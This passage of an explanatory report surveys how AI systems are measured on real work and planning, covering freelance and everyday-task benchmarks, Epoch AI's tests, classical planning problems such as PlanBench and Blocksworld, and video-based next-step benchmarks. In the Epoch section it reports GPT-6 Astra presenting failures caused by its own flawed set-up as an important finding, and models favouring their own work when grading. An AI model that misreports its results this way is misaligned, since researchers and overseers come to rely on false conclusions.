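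The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human evaluators compare each piece of AI work with one that a paid professional produced, and the main score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). When the index appeared in October 2025, a panel of 40 judged that the best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). By July 2026 the best score was 16 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

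Within a few months of each other, one model matched professionals on GDPval, and the best agent on the Remote Labor Index matched them on only one project in forty. The models and the fields of work differ, so grading alone can't explain the gap. Still, the gap shows that "as good as a professional" means little unless the tasks are specified.

Acceptance has the weakness that it depends on who is accepting. A client with a deadline tomorrow may take work that is worse than a professional's, and a fussy client may reject work that is just as good. Simple agreement between judges can also make them look more consistent than they are. Suppose two judges each accept 80 of 100 plans and give the same verdict on 76. If they had accepted plans at random at that rate, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent anyway. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for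 this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance, so these judges agree only weakly on what is acceptable.

### Everyday plans in LifeVal

*LifeVal*, a benchmark OpenAI announced on 2 November 2026, measures how well AI helps people with everyday tasks, from finding childcare to dealing with government paperwork. It started from what people want done, whereas most benchmarks start from what researchers can easily test. According to 杨's *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* (2026), OpenAI first consulted surveys of how people spend their time, then asked a representative sample of 3,995 people where they would most like help from a personal AI assistant. Many of the resulting tasks are planning problems with no single right answer, such as choosing a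 kindergarten after a move, planning meals for a parent with diabetes and organising volunteers to prepare for a flood.

A model's score is its average "reward" over several attempts at each task, averaged over all 169 tasks with equal weight. *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), an explanation on a Korean developers' forum, lists 49.3 percent for GPT-5.2, 80.0 for GPT-5.6 and 80.6 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 scored far higher than GPT-5.2, but the 0.6-point gap between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra may be chance, since OpenAI has not published margins of error. GPT-5.6 also did the work at about half the estimated cost of GPT-6 Astra, so it would rank ahead on value for money.

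Scores on the published examples are higher still, at 93.1 percent for finding a kindergarten, 98.0 for the flood volunteers and 90.4 for the diabetic parent's meals. The meaning of such a score depends on which points the model lost. A kindergarten plan that gets the distance, fees and opening hours right but misses the registration deadline leaves the child without a place. OpenAI has not released the full set of tasks or the scoring code, so outsiders can't check how heavily an error like that counts.

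Without a human baseline, a score of 80.6 percent also doesn't show whether a model plans better or worse than people. GPT-6 Astra would be better at planning family life than the average busy parent if such parents averaged 60 percent, but worse if they averaged 95 percent.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to make the comparison with people concrete by testing models on its own work. In October 2026 its researchers gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart report that each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

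In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models' work on the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. The score is the percentage of those criteria that the work met, and at 100 percent Epoch would be content to hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65 percent each. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces if an employee had submitted it.

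They also warn that 65 percent does not mean 65 percent of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier criteria. An example from research design shows what the harder ones involve. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. An experienced researcher who saw that many empty answers would suspect the set-up and change the plan. In general, the models being evaluated could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

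The second round followed on 17 November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and graded their work by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. No model met the employee standard on any task. The two leaders score roughly the same on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, so the 17-point gap on real work did not appear in their benchmark scores.

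On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. Settling for a first attempt is a failure of planning because it leaves the alternatives unexamined. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people. Letting models grade plans might save money, but this bias would favour the models in a test of whether they have reached human level.

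Two features of the tests affect what "no model on any task" means. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Dropping tasks once models can do them will always make models look further behind than they are on the job as a whole. The models also worked under stricter conditions than people normally do. Ho notes that his colleagues usually give him many comments on a draft, while the models in the October round got none. His experiment suggests that feedback would not have closed the whole gap at the time, though he ran it with a much older model.

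Epoch's standard is also one employer's requirement, not the average performance of a group of people. Some employees might miss it on a first attempt, and another employer might accept less. In Hong's study, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on the analysis of a data centre but fell short of what Epoch expects from its staff. Whether they reached human level on that task depends on whether Epoch would otherwise have paid a contractor or an employee to do it.

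## Planning from written rules

Epoch AI's researchers had to judge by hand whether a piece of work was good enough, but a program can judge the answer to a classical planning problem. Researchers have used such problems since 2022 to test whether language models can plan at all. For about two years, the models did so poorly that several groups concluded they couldn't. The best models of 2026 solve about as many hard problems as the best conventional planners, and much of the argument is now about how the models do it.

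### Blocks under other names

The best-known part of PlanBench (2022) is Blocksworld, a puzzle in which one hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can hold one block at a time and can't lift a block that has another on top. Valmeekam and colleagues generated 600 problems with three to five blocks that need up to 16 steps. Each prompt gave the model the rules in plain English, one solved example and a new problem. Software then translated the model's answer into formal notation and checked every step. InstructGPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2022, solved 41 of the 600 (6.8 percent), and GPT-4, released in 2023, solved 206 (34.3 percent).

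PlanBench also tests the parts of planning separately. Given a starting state and a sequence of actions, GPT-4 described the resulting state correctly in only 31.8 percent of cases, so it had trouble keeping track of the state even when it had no actions to choose. It did better, at 65.3 percent, when the answer was the opening of the plan in the example.

To find out how much the models relied on what they already knew about blocks, the researchers renamed the actions and relations. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists one such vocabulary: "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome", and a block on top of another "craves" it. If block d is on block c and the goal is to have c on a, the plan in this vocabulary is "feast d from c, succumb d, attack c, overcome c from a". A conventional planner uses names only as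 labels, so the renaming does not change the problem it has to solve.

GPT-4 did much worse on Blocksworld problems when their terms were renamed. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that, without a solved example, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 ordinary problems, one of those renamed with misleading words and none of those renamed with random strings. Even the model trained specially for planning in *Chasing Progress* solved no renamed problems. This model tended to ignore the new description and write actions from ordinary Blocksworld, as one would expect from a system that recalls plans instead of working them out from the rules.

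Renaming would make planning harder for many people too, because they also use the meaning of words when they plan and would struggle to keep track of what craves what. A lower score after renaming shows that a model relied on the names, but not that it plans worse than a person would with the same odd vocabulary.

### Kambhampati's argument

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who helped create PlanBench, gave the most influential explanation of these failures. His *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) describes what models do as "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what was stored, a language model builds a likely continuation word by word, so its plan resembles plans in its training data but may not work.

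*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) developed this into a general argument, starting with computing time. A model does the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question, while planning problems can vary enormously in how long they take to solve. A system that answers "yes" or "no" after a fixed amount of work can't have carried out a search that might need a thousand times more.

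Kambhampati and colleagues then distinguish knowing about a kind of task from assembling a plan for it. A model asked for a wedding plan will mention the venue, the caterer and the flowers, and the plan will read well even though nobody has checked that the caterer can get into the hall while the florist is still at work. They think many claims of planning ability came from tasks where such conflicts didn't matter or a person quietly resolved them. As evidence, they note that models produced more workable plans when the experimenters relaxed the rules so that actions no longer interfered with one another.

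They also denied that models could improve their answers by checking them. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour. It was no better at checking colourings than at finding them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

The argument about computing time has weakened the most. It holds for a model that answers immediately, but a model that first writes thousands of tokens of reasoning can spend more computation on harder problems. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered that step-by-step methods change the original prompt or training. That is true, but the limit on computation still doesn't apply to models that use those methods.

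### A model that proposes and a program that checks

Kambhampati's conclusion was that models should suggest plans and something else should check them. He and his colleagues called the arrangement LLM-Modulo. It works as a loop:

1. The model receives the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. A set of "critics" examines the plan. Some check strict requirements, such as whether every action is possible or the trip stays within budget. Others judge style and may themselves be language models.
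3. If a strict critic objects, a controller collects the objections and sends them back. The feedback can be as brief as "try again" or can list every error.
4. The model writes a new plan, and the loop continues until all the strict critics are satisfied or the attempts run out.

People help write the rules for each domain and clarify each problem, but they don't correct plans inside the loop, because the plans might then come from their hints.

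With up to 15 rounds of feedback, this raised performance to 82 percent on Blocksworld and 70 percent on Logistics, a delivery domain. It reached only about 10 percent on renamed Blocksworld, which shows that having critics reject bad plans isn't enough if the model never proposes a good one. The guarantee also depends on how accurate and complete the critics' description of the world is. If it leaves out the fact that the florist is using the hall, the critics will approve the caterer's arrival.

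### The first reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested it within a week in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. It solved 97.8 percent of the original 600 Blocksworld problems, compared with 62.6 percent for the best earlier model. On the version with misleading words, it solved 52.8 percent, while no earlier model had reached 5 percent. On the version with random strings, it solved 37.3 percent.

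The improvement was mostly limited to small problems. On 110 larger ones that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6 percent. The researchers also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals. It correctly called 27 of them unsolvable and wrote a full plan for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem and cost $42 per hundred.

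Kambhampati's group changed its description accordingly. It had described earlier models as approximate retrievers, but *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) calls o1 an "approximate reasoner" and recommends it as a better but still fallible source of candidate plans for LLM-Modulo.

### Three hundred and sixty new problems

The strongest evidence that models can now plan from written rules comes from the 2026 version of a study by Corrêa and colleagues. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new problems in each, so no model could have seen the answers. Most were far harder than PlanBench's. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps.

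Each model received the formal rules, the problem, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. VAL, a validation program, checked every plan. The researchers ran three conventional planners on the same problems, with 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory for each. Two of these planners had won divisions of the 2023 competition.

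Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems. Scorpion Maidu, the best of the planners, solved 234, and the other two solved 227 and 204. GPT-5 solved 205. The older GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 none. The researchers then replaced every name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems and GPT-5 solved 152, while GPT-4.1 solved none. The results by domain, out of 45, were:

| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, renamed | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed |
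|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
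| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total** | | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

The overall lead of 11 problems, or 3.1 percentage points, is small. If the two scores came from independent samples of problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 percentage points. The lead also depends on two domains, Childsnack and Spanner. Without them, Scorpion Maidu would be ahead by 181 to 156.

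The Spanner domain illustrates why a model might beat a planner. A worker walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, picking up spanners on the way, and each spanner breaks after tightening one nut. Anyone who understands the rules can easily see that the worker should pick up every spanner before reaching the gate. But planners often estimate the distance to the goal as if actions never made any fact false. In that estimate a spanner never breaks, so one seems to be enough for all the nuts, and the search can waste a lot of time on paths that leave the other spanners behind. A model that finds the general rule only has to apply it repeatedly. Corrêa and colleagues found that models did especially well in domains with such repetitive patterns.

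In Sokoban, by contrast, no simple routine works for every level, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only a third of the problems. It did about as badly in Rovers, where it solved 16 problems and the best planner solved 34. The model averaged 68 percent across the eight domains, but its ability to plan varied widely between them.

The models' longest plans are still impressive. Several exceeded 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced a valid lift plan of 1,729 steps. If every step had the same independent chance of being right, a model would need 99.65 percent accuracy per step to have an even chance of completing 200 steps, and 99.96 percent to have an even chance of completing 1,729. No model from the early PlanBench tests came close to that accuracy.

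### What the test left open

Gemini 3.1 Pro still recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport after renaming. It solved seven fewer problems in those four domains when they were renamed (97, down from 104) and seven fewer in the four it didn't recognise (134, down from 141). Recognising a domain therefore made little visible difference, although the groups differ in difficulty and this isn't a controlled comparison.

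The test accepted any valid plan, however long. Corrêa and colleagues say conventional planners are still decisively better at finding the shortest plan. The models usually solve Blocksworld problems by first putting all the blocks on the table, which would often fail a test that required the shortest plan.

The planners used far less computing power than the language models. Each planner ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds when it succeeded. DeepSeek-R1, an open model that solved 157 problems, needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of graphics memory to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated far more reasoning text when the names were missing and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens. The planners might have solved more problems with comparable computing power, so the scores compare the systems as people normally use them, not their efficiency.

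When a conventional planner finds no plan, it returns nothing, but a model may return an invalid plan that looks just like a valid one. The user needs a checker to tell them apart, and Kambhampati's advice to use one still holds for any task where a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Is it still retrieval?

Kambhampati no longer disputes that reasoning models can solve hard problems. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model had solved a famous geometry problem, he told Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times" (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026). But he still described what the models do as approximate retrieval, which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his view, they usually absorb many examples of what the steps for solving a type of problem look like and combine them into something plausible, without learning the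 algorithm.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with networks trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the steps that a standard search algorithm took, and the resulting path. The researchers then swapped the records, so that each maze came with another maze's record. The networks' accuracy stayed high, and dropped only when the researchers mixed correct and swapped records. The text that a model writes before its answer can therefore help it without being a valid derivation of that answer.

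The same paper suggests why reasoning models improved so much. A program checks their final answers during training, so the checker that LLM-Modulo placed beside the model has, in effect, shaped the model itself. If this is right, the progress since 2024 partly confirms Kambhampati's view that good planning depends on outside checking, but contradicts his claim that models could not plan by themselves.

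Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons "like a human would". An earlier Apple study had found that reasoning models collapse on harder puzzles, but Bubeck attributed that result to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Outsiders can't fully check his account, because OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning. Kambhampati's maze experiment is also limited as evidence, because it used networks trained for a single task, which may work differently from a large general model.

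The results of Corrêa and colleagues narrow the disagreement about retrieval, because the problems were new and the random names left little familiar text to retrieve. If "retrieval" includes recalling a method and applying it correctly for hundreds of steps, much of human planning is retrieval too. A test can separate retrieval from working from the rules only when no relevant method is available to recall, since only a system that can work from the rules alone should then succeed.

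### New problems in new domains

In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of Alibaba's Qwen-3, with 1.7 billion weights, on 40,000 solved problems from ten domains. On new problems from the same domains, 82.9 percent of its plans were valid, but on 500 problems from two domains outside this training set, none were. The failed plans rarely broke the rules but mostly looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal, so the model had learned how actions work but not how to choose them.

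Small changes in presentation also had large effects. Switching to a more compact format, which removed the time stamps and brackets from the plans but kept their content, cut the success rate in Blocksworld from 90 percent to 4. Replacing all names with arbitrary symbols reduced the average success rate by 11.5 points and took one domain, Maintenance, from 98 percent to zero. The researchers then rewarded a model trained on the compact format whenever VAL accepted its plan. This raised its Blocksworld score to 92 percent, but its score on the two domains it had not trained on stayed at zero.

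Belcamino and colleagues acknowledge that results from one small model and two new domains can't establish what much larger models do. Gemini 3.1 Pro has trained on far more material, and transfer may need that breadth. But their study also points to a gap in the evidence for large models. Corrêa and colleagues wrote new problems in domains that had been public since 2023 or earlier. Their results show that Gemini 3.1 Pro can handle new cases of known types of problem, under names it has never seen, but not how it would do in a domain invented after its training.

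*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) tested models on one such domain, in which a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs, and on three established ones. The descriptions left out some of the rules, so the model had to infer, for example, that a ring underneath another can't move. The best model planning directly solved 74.5 percent of the 106 problems. In the proposed system, a model writes out the rules formally, tests and corrects them, and passes them to Fast Downward, which finds the plan. This system solved 89.6 percent. Models thus planned fairly well from incomplete rules, but they did better when Fast Downward did the search.

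Other tests of recent models have produced very different results. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved all 96 of its hard problems in Blocksworld and Grippers, a robotics domain, while Fast Downward solved 20. However, the researchers chose these problems because they were difficult for planners, and stopped each planner after five minutes. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same model solved just 6.2 percent of renamed PlanBench problems with only a few blocks, while Claude 4.6 solved 60.5 percent. Lack of ability is unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's low score, since the older GPT-5 had solved 42 percent of Corrêa and colleagues' much larger renamed problems. The prompt, the misleading vocabulary or the amount of reasoning allowed could each have made the difference, and a single score for GPT-5.2 does not show their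 effects.

A model can also solve whole problems while doing poorly on the component skills. In *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel et al. (2026) asked models to do tasks such as listing every action possible in a given state. With a few exceptions, the models scored below 65 percent. This can happen because a plan needs only one suitable action at each step, while a complete list must include every possible action.

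### How this compares with people

Corrêa and colleagues compared models with planners and didn't test any people. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* included a human baseline, in which people received an example and the same description of Blocksworld as the models. But that baseline applies to small puzzles, on which reasoning models have been close to perfect since 2024.

The right human baseline for the large problems isn't obvious. With 477 blocks, a plan that first puts every block on the table takes at most four actions per block, or 1,908 actions. Most people could find that method, but few could write out nearly 2,000 steps by hand without a slip, so their failures would mainly reflect limits of patience and care. A programmer with a computer would write a short loop to produce the plan. Models can do this too. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*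 (2026) cites work in which general strategies of this kind solved every test problem in 14 domains, and examines how to prove that they would solve all the others. Whether Gemini 3.1 Pro is above or below human level on these problems therefore depends largely on whether the people, and the model, may use tools.

A high score on planning from written rules is also weak evidence of general intelligence, because Scorpion Maidu scores similarly and can only solve planning problems. But the results do refute the general claim that language models cannot plan. They also make it harder to blame a model's failures elsewhere on an inability to search for a sequence of actions or keep track of its effects.

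Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 can both take in images, but in this test they received text that listed every object, every relevant fact and the effects of every action. With the cooking video from *EgoPlan-Bench*, the model can't plan until it has worked out from the picture that the yogurt is still in its tub and the meat is already in the pan.

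## Choosing the next step from video and images

EgoPlan-Bench tests whether a model can read such details from a recording and pick the next step. In the original tests, the best model answered 38 percent of questions correctly, where guessing would give 25 percent. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 75.9 percent. It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from better planning, because a model can also score higher by seeing more accurately or by learning what this type of question looks like.

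### From a recording to a question

The videos come from Epic-Kitchens and Ego4D, two large collections in which people wore cameras during everyday activities. Both collections include short, timed descriptions of each action, such as "open yogurt". The makers of *EgoPlan-Bench* turned these into questions in five steps:

1. GPT-4 read the descriptions and worked out an overall goal, subgoals and smaller subgoals for each recording. For example, "make coffee with milk and toast with butter and jam" contains "making coffee with milk", which contains "brew coffee into mug".
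2. The researchers kept only goals that took between 4 and 20 actions.
3. Every action under a goal became the right answer to one question, so a goal with ten actions gave ten questions. The model sees the video from the start of the task until half a second before that action. Without the gap, a hand already touching the tap would give the answer away.
4. Three other actions from the same goal, picked at random, became the wrong options.
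5. Two people answered each question independently. The researchers kept it only if both chose what the person in the video had actually done next.

This left 4,939 questions. All four options in each question belong to the same task, so the model has to see how far the cook has got and can't rely on knowing that yogurt goes with meat.

Of the 28 models in the study, 24 scored below 30 percent on the 3,355 questions of the validation set, and GPT-4V came first with 37.98 percent. The researchers attributed the low scores to three weaknesses. Models favoured options whose wording resembled the goal, whatever the video showed. They also missed changes in the video, and one chose to pour olive oil on a salad that already had it. The third weakness, and the only one that is clearly a failure to plan, was not applying everyday knowledge. For instance, models put leftovers away without first closing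 the container.

### What the answer key rewards

The right answer to each question is what one person did next, but there can be more than one reasonable next step. For example, someone making coffee and toast can start with either. The researchers therefore told the annotators to prefer the action that should come earliest, and to skip any question that still had more than one reasonable answer. The remaining answers are sound, but this filter removed the questions in which a planner has a real choice. A model also never has to propose a step or a whole plan, because it only has to recognise the right step among four options.

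The filter makes human accuracy high by construction. Suppose people match the recorded action 90 percent of the time on half of the candidate questions and 50 percent of the time on the other half, for an average of 70 percent. A question stays in if two people both match. On the questions that stay in, a third person would be right

(0.9³ + 0.5³) / (0.9² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.81

or 81 percent of the time, although people in general have not become any better at the task. The two people who did the filtering would have a perfect score.

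A real example is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions that people should find easy. Four people answered each of 315 candidate questions, and 80.3 percent of their answers were right. The researchers then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with others that were faulty. On the remaining 136 questions, the same people's accuracy was 90.8 percent, and the selection rule guaranteed that it would be at least 75 percent.

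*EgoPlan-Bench* has no human baseline, so nobody can tell whether 75.9 percent is below human level or close to it. The annotators earned about $7 an hour and about $2,500 in total, which implies about 360 hours of work, or at most about two minutes per answer. *EgoPlan-Bench2* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, cites the original as "Benchmarking Egocentric Embodied Planning with Multimodal Large Language Models". The words "human-level planning" therefore seem to have been added to the original's title in a revision, which did not include a measurement of human performance.

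### What a small model gained from training

*EgoPlan-Bench* also describes an attempt to teach the skill by fine-tuning Video-LLaMA, a model with about 7 billion weights. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on examples of a particular kind. The examples here included 50,000 questions that the same procedure had produced from Epic-Kitchens, without human checking. The model's overall score rose from 28.58 to 51.83 percent, well above GPT-4V's.

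On questions from Epic-Kitchens, the source of the training videos, the score rose by 26.8 points, from 27.88 to 54.65. On questions from Ego4D, which was not used for the training questions, it rose by 14.0 points, from 30.44 to 44.42. About half of the gain carried over to the new source. The two sources are similar, though, since Qiu and colleagues describe the questions from both as kitchen scenes.

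Some of the gain probably came from practising the test itself. During training, the researchers penalised the model whenever it scored a wrong action from the same task above the right one. The test requires the same comparison, and leaving out this penalty lowered the overall score by 2.9 points. Leaving out training to list the actions in a video lowered the score by 2.3 points on Epic-Kitchens but only 0.1 on Ego4D, so this training helped almost only on the familiar collection. No single omission lowered the overall score by more than about three points. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the 50,000 questions, but we can't tell from the experiment whether those taught the model to plan, to follow a video or to recognise how GPT-4 divides up a cooking session.

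In a newer experiment, training on first-person video improved a model's answers about such video but hardly changed its other scores. *ACE-Brain-0.7* (2026) presents a 9-billion-weight model of the same name, which its developers made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on material that included 3.7 million questions about human videos, robot recordings and simulations. They also trained two versions on a quarter of these questions, one with the first-person part and one without. Including it raised the score on EgoPlan-Bench, which tests models on first-person video, from 58.7 to 72.7 percent. On five other benchmarks of task understanding, the two versions were within 1.6 points of each other.

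The model did learn to follow what was happening, as well as the format of the questions. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B lost only 1.2 points on EgoPlan-Bench when it saw only the last frame, so it had barely been using the history of the task. A version trained only on the 3.7 million questions lost 12.1 points with just the last frame and 31.5 when the frames were in the wrong order. The developers also asked the same question, with the same options, at two moments of one recording between which the right answer had changed. Qwen3.5-9B answered correctly at both moments in 15.8 percent of 114 such pairs, and the trained version did so in 54.4 percent.

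### Crossing off finished steps

EgoPlan-Bench2 extends the same kind of question beyond the kitchen. Its 1,321 questions cover 24 scenarios, from laundry and gardening to laboratory work and blacksmithing. To make the questions harder to answer without following the video, Qiu and colleagues removed those that GPT-4 could answer from the text alone and rejected any final frame from which another model could guess the next action. Of the 21 models they tested, GPT-4V again scored highest, at 32.63 percent. It did better on daily life (36.67 percent) than on work (27.72 percent). These scores are from 2024 and are weak evidence about current models.

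In an experiment on 869 of the questions, the researchers gave GPT-4V various kinds of help. A written description of the video made no difference. Boxes drawn around the important objects in the last frame raised the score from 32.80 to 37.63 percent, and a list of past actions that GPT-4V had written itself raised it to 36.71 percent. The true list of past actions raised it to 51.67 percent, removing more than a quarter of the errors. GPT-4V had evidently been misreading the history of the task.

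It might seem that the remaining errors must be failures of planning, and that GPT-4V could plan the next step about half the time once it knew the history. But the list also offers a shortcut. All four options are steps of one task, so anybody who has the list can cross off those already done. Suppose that each step occurs once and that a solver crosses off the finished options and guesses among the others. In the order of the recording, the right answer is equally likely to be the first, second, third or last of the four options. If it is the last, the solver has crossed off everything else and is certain to be right. If it is the first, there is nothing to cross off and the chance is one in four. The average is

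(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 ≈ 0.52

GPT-4V's score of 51.67 percent is almost exactly what this solver would get, even though the solver can't put any two future steps in order. The match may be partly luck, because real recordings repeat some steps and the researchers filtered the questions. Even so, a model can score about 50 percent on such a test without planning, as long as it knows which steps have been done. The fine-tuned Video-LLaMA's score on EgoPlan-Bench was about the same, at 51.83 percent.

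### Scores in 2026

The best current models are well past that point. The developers of *ACE-Brain-0.7* ran EgoPlan-Bench on 17 models and published the results in November 2026:

| Model | Score on EgoPlan-Bench |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.9% |
| ACE-Brain-0.7 (9 billion weights) | 74.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.1% |
| PhysBrain 1.5 (8 billion weights) | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.8% |

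Assuming that each model guessed whenever it could not work out the answer, GPT-6 Astra worked out about 68 percent of the answers and GPT-4V about 17 percent. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different prompts and numbers of frames, but differences in set-up are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The table also shows that a system can do well on this benchmark without being generally intelligent. A specialised model that could run on one good graphics card comes within 1.5 points of one of the most capable general models in the world.

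The three leading models tend to make the same mistake of skipping ahead. On the Epic-Kitchens questions, their wrong answers fall among the three steps after the correct one 11 to 12 percentage points more often than chance would predict. For example, a model may choose to put a container in the fridge before anyone has closed it. This could be a planning error, if the model failed to put closing the lid first, or a vision error, if it mistook an open container for a closed one. Both errors produce the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which one occurred.

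### Plan-Bench (2026)

A benchmark from October 2026 asks for more than the next step. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Bench*, wrote 699 questions about images of physical scenes, some photographed and some computer-generated. A question can include up to 16 images. There are three groups:

- Spatial cognition (259 questions) includes telling objects from their reflections and combining several views of a scene.
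- Temporal reasoning (210 questions) includes judging how far an activity has progressed and counting objects across a sequence of images without counting any of them twice.
- Multi-step planning (230 questions) asks for a sequence of actions, usually four to six steps long and never more than ten.

The researchers separate planning from execution by having the model only write its answer as text. A good plan therefore can't fail because of a robot's clumsy grip, as it can in tests where a robot has to carry the plan out.

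Unlike EgoPlan-Bench, this benchmark allows for several good answers. For 486 of the questions, the researchers wrote notes on what else to accept, such as two steps in either order or another name for the same object. A language model compares each answer with the reference and the notes. Its grades matched those of human graders on all 200 answers in a sample. This method works as long as the question writers have thought of all the good plans. It doesn't simulate the plan to check whether it reaches the goal, the way a validator does for classical problems.

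The researchers tested 28 models. The table gives the results for the five commercial ones, in percent, with the planning questions broken down by type:

| | Qwen3.8-Max | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial cognition | 66.4 | 69.5 | 56.4 | 42.5 | 39.8 |
| Temporal reasoning | 78.1 | 78.6 | 69.5 | 49.1 | 57.1 |
| Multi-step planning | 81.7 | 63.5 | 73.0 | 63.5 | 43.9 |
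| – order actions under stated constraints | 92.0 | 68.0 | 52.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| – plan with limited container space | 86.7 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| – rearrange objects to match a target | 58.0 | 10.0 | 62.0 | 34.0 | 10.0 |
| – respect prerequisites between steps | 84.0 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 68.0 | 56.0 |
| – find a route | 90.0 | 78.0 | 84.0 | 66.0 | 40.0 |
| **All questions** | **75.0** | **70.2** | **65.8** | **51.4** | **46.4** |

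Guessing would earn 6.5 percent overall, since most questions are not multiple choice. There is no human baseline. Three reviewers had to agree that each reference answer was correct, which shows that people can solve the questions but not how often a typical person would. Each type of planning question has only 30 to 50 examples, so differences of a few points within a row mean little.

The differences between rows are much larger. Kimi K3 solved 93.3 percent of the problems about container space and 10 percent of those about rearranging objects. If these tasks all drew on one ability to plan, a model's scores on them should be closer together. Some of the spread may reflect how hard the images are to read, and the container questions are easier in that they offer four answers to choose from.

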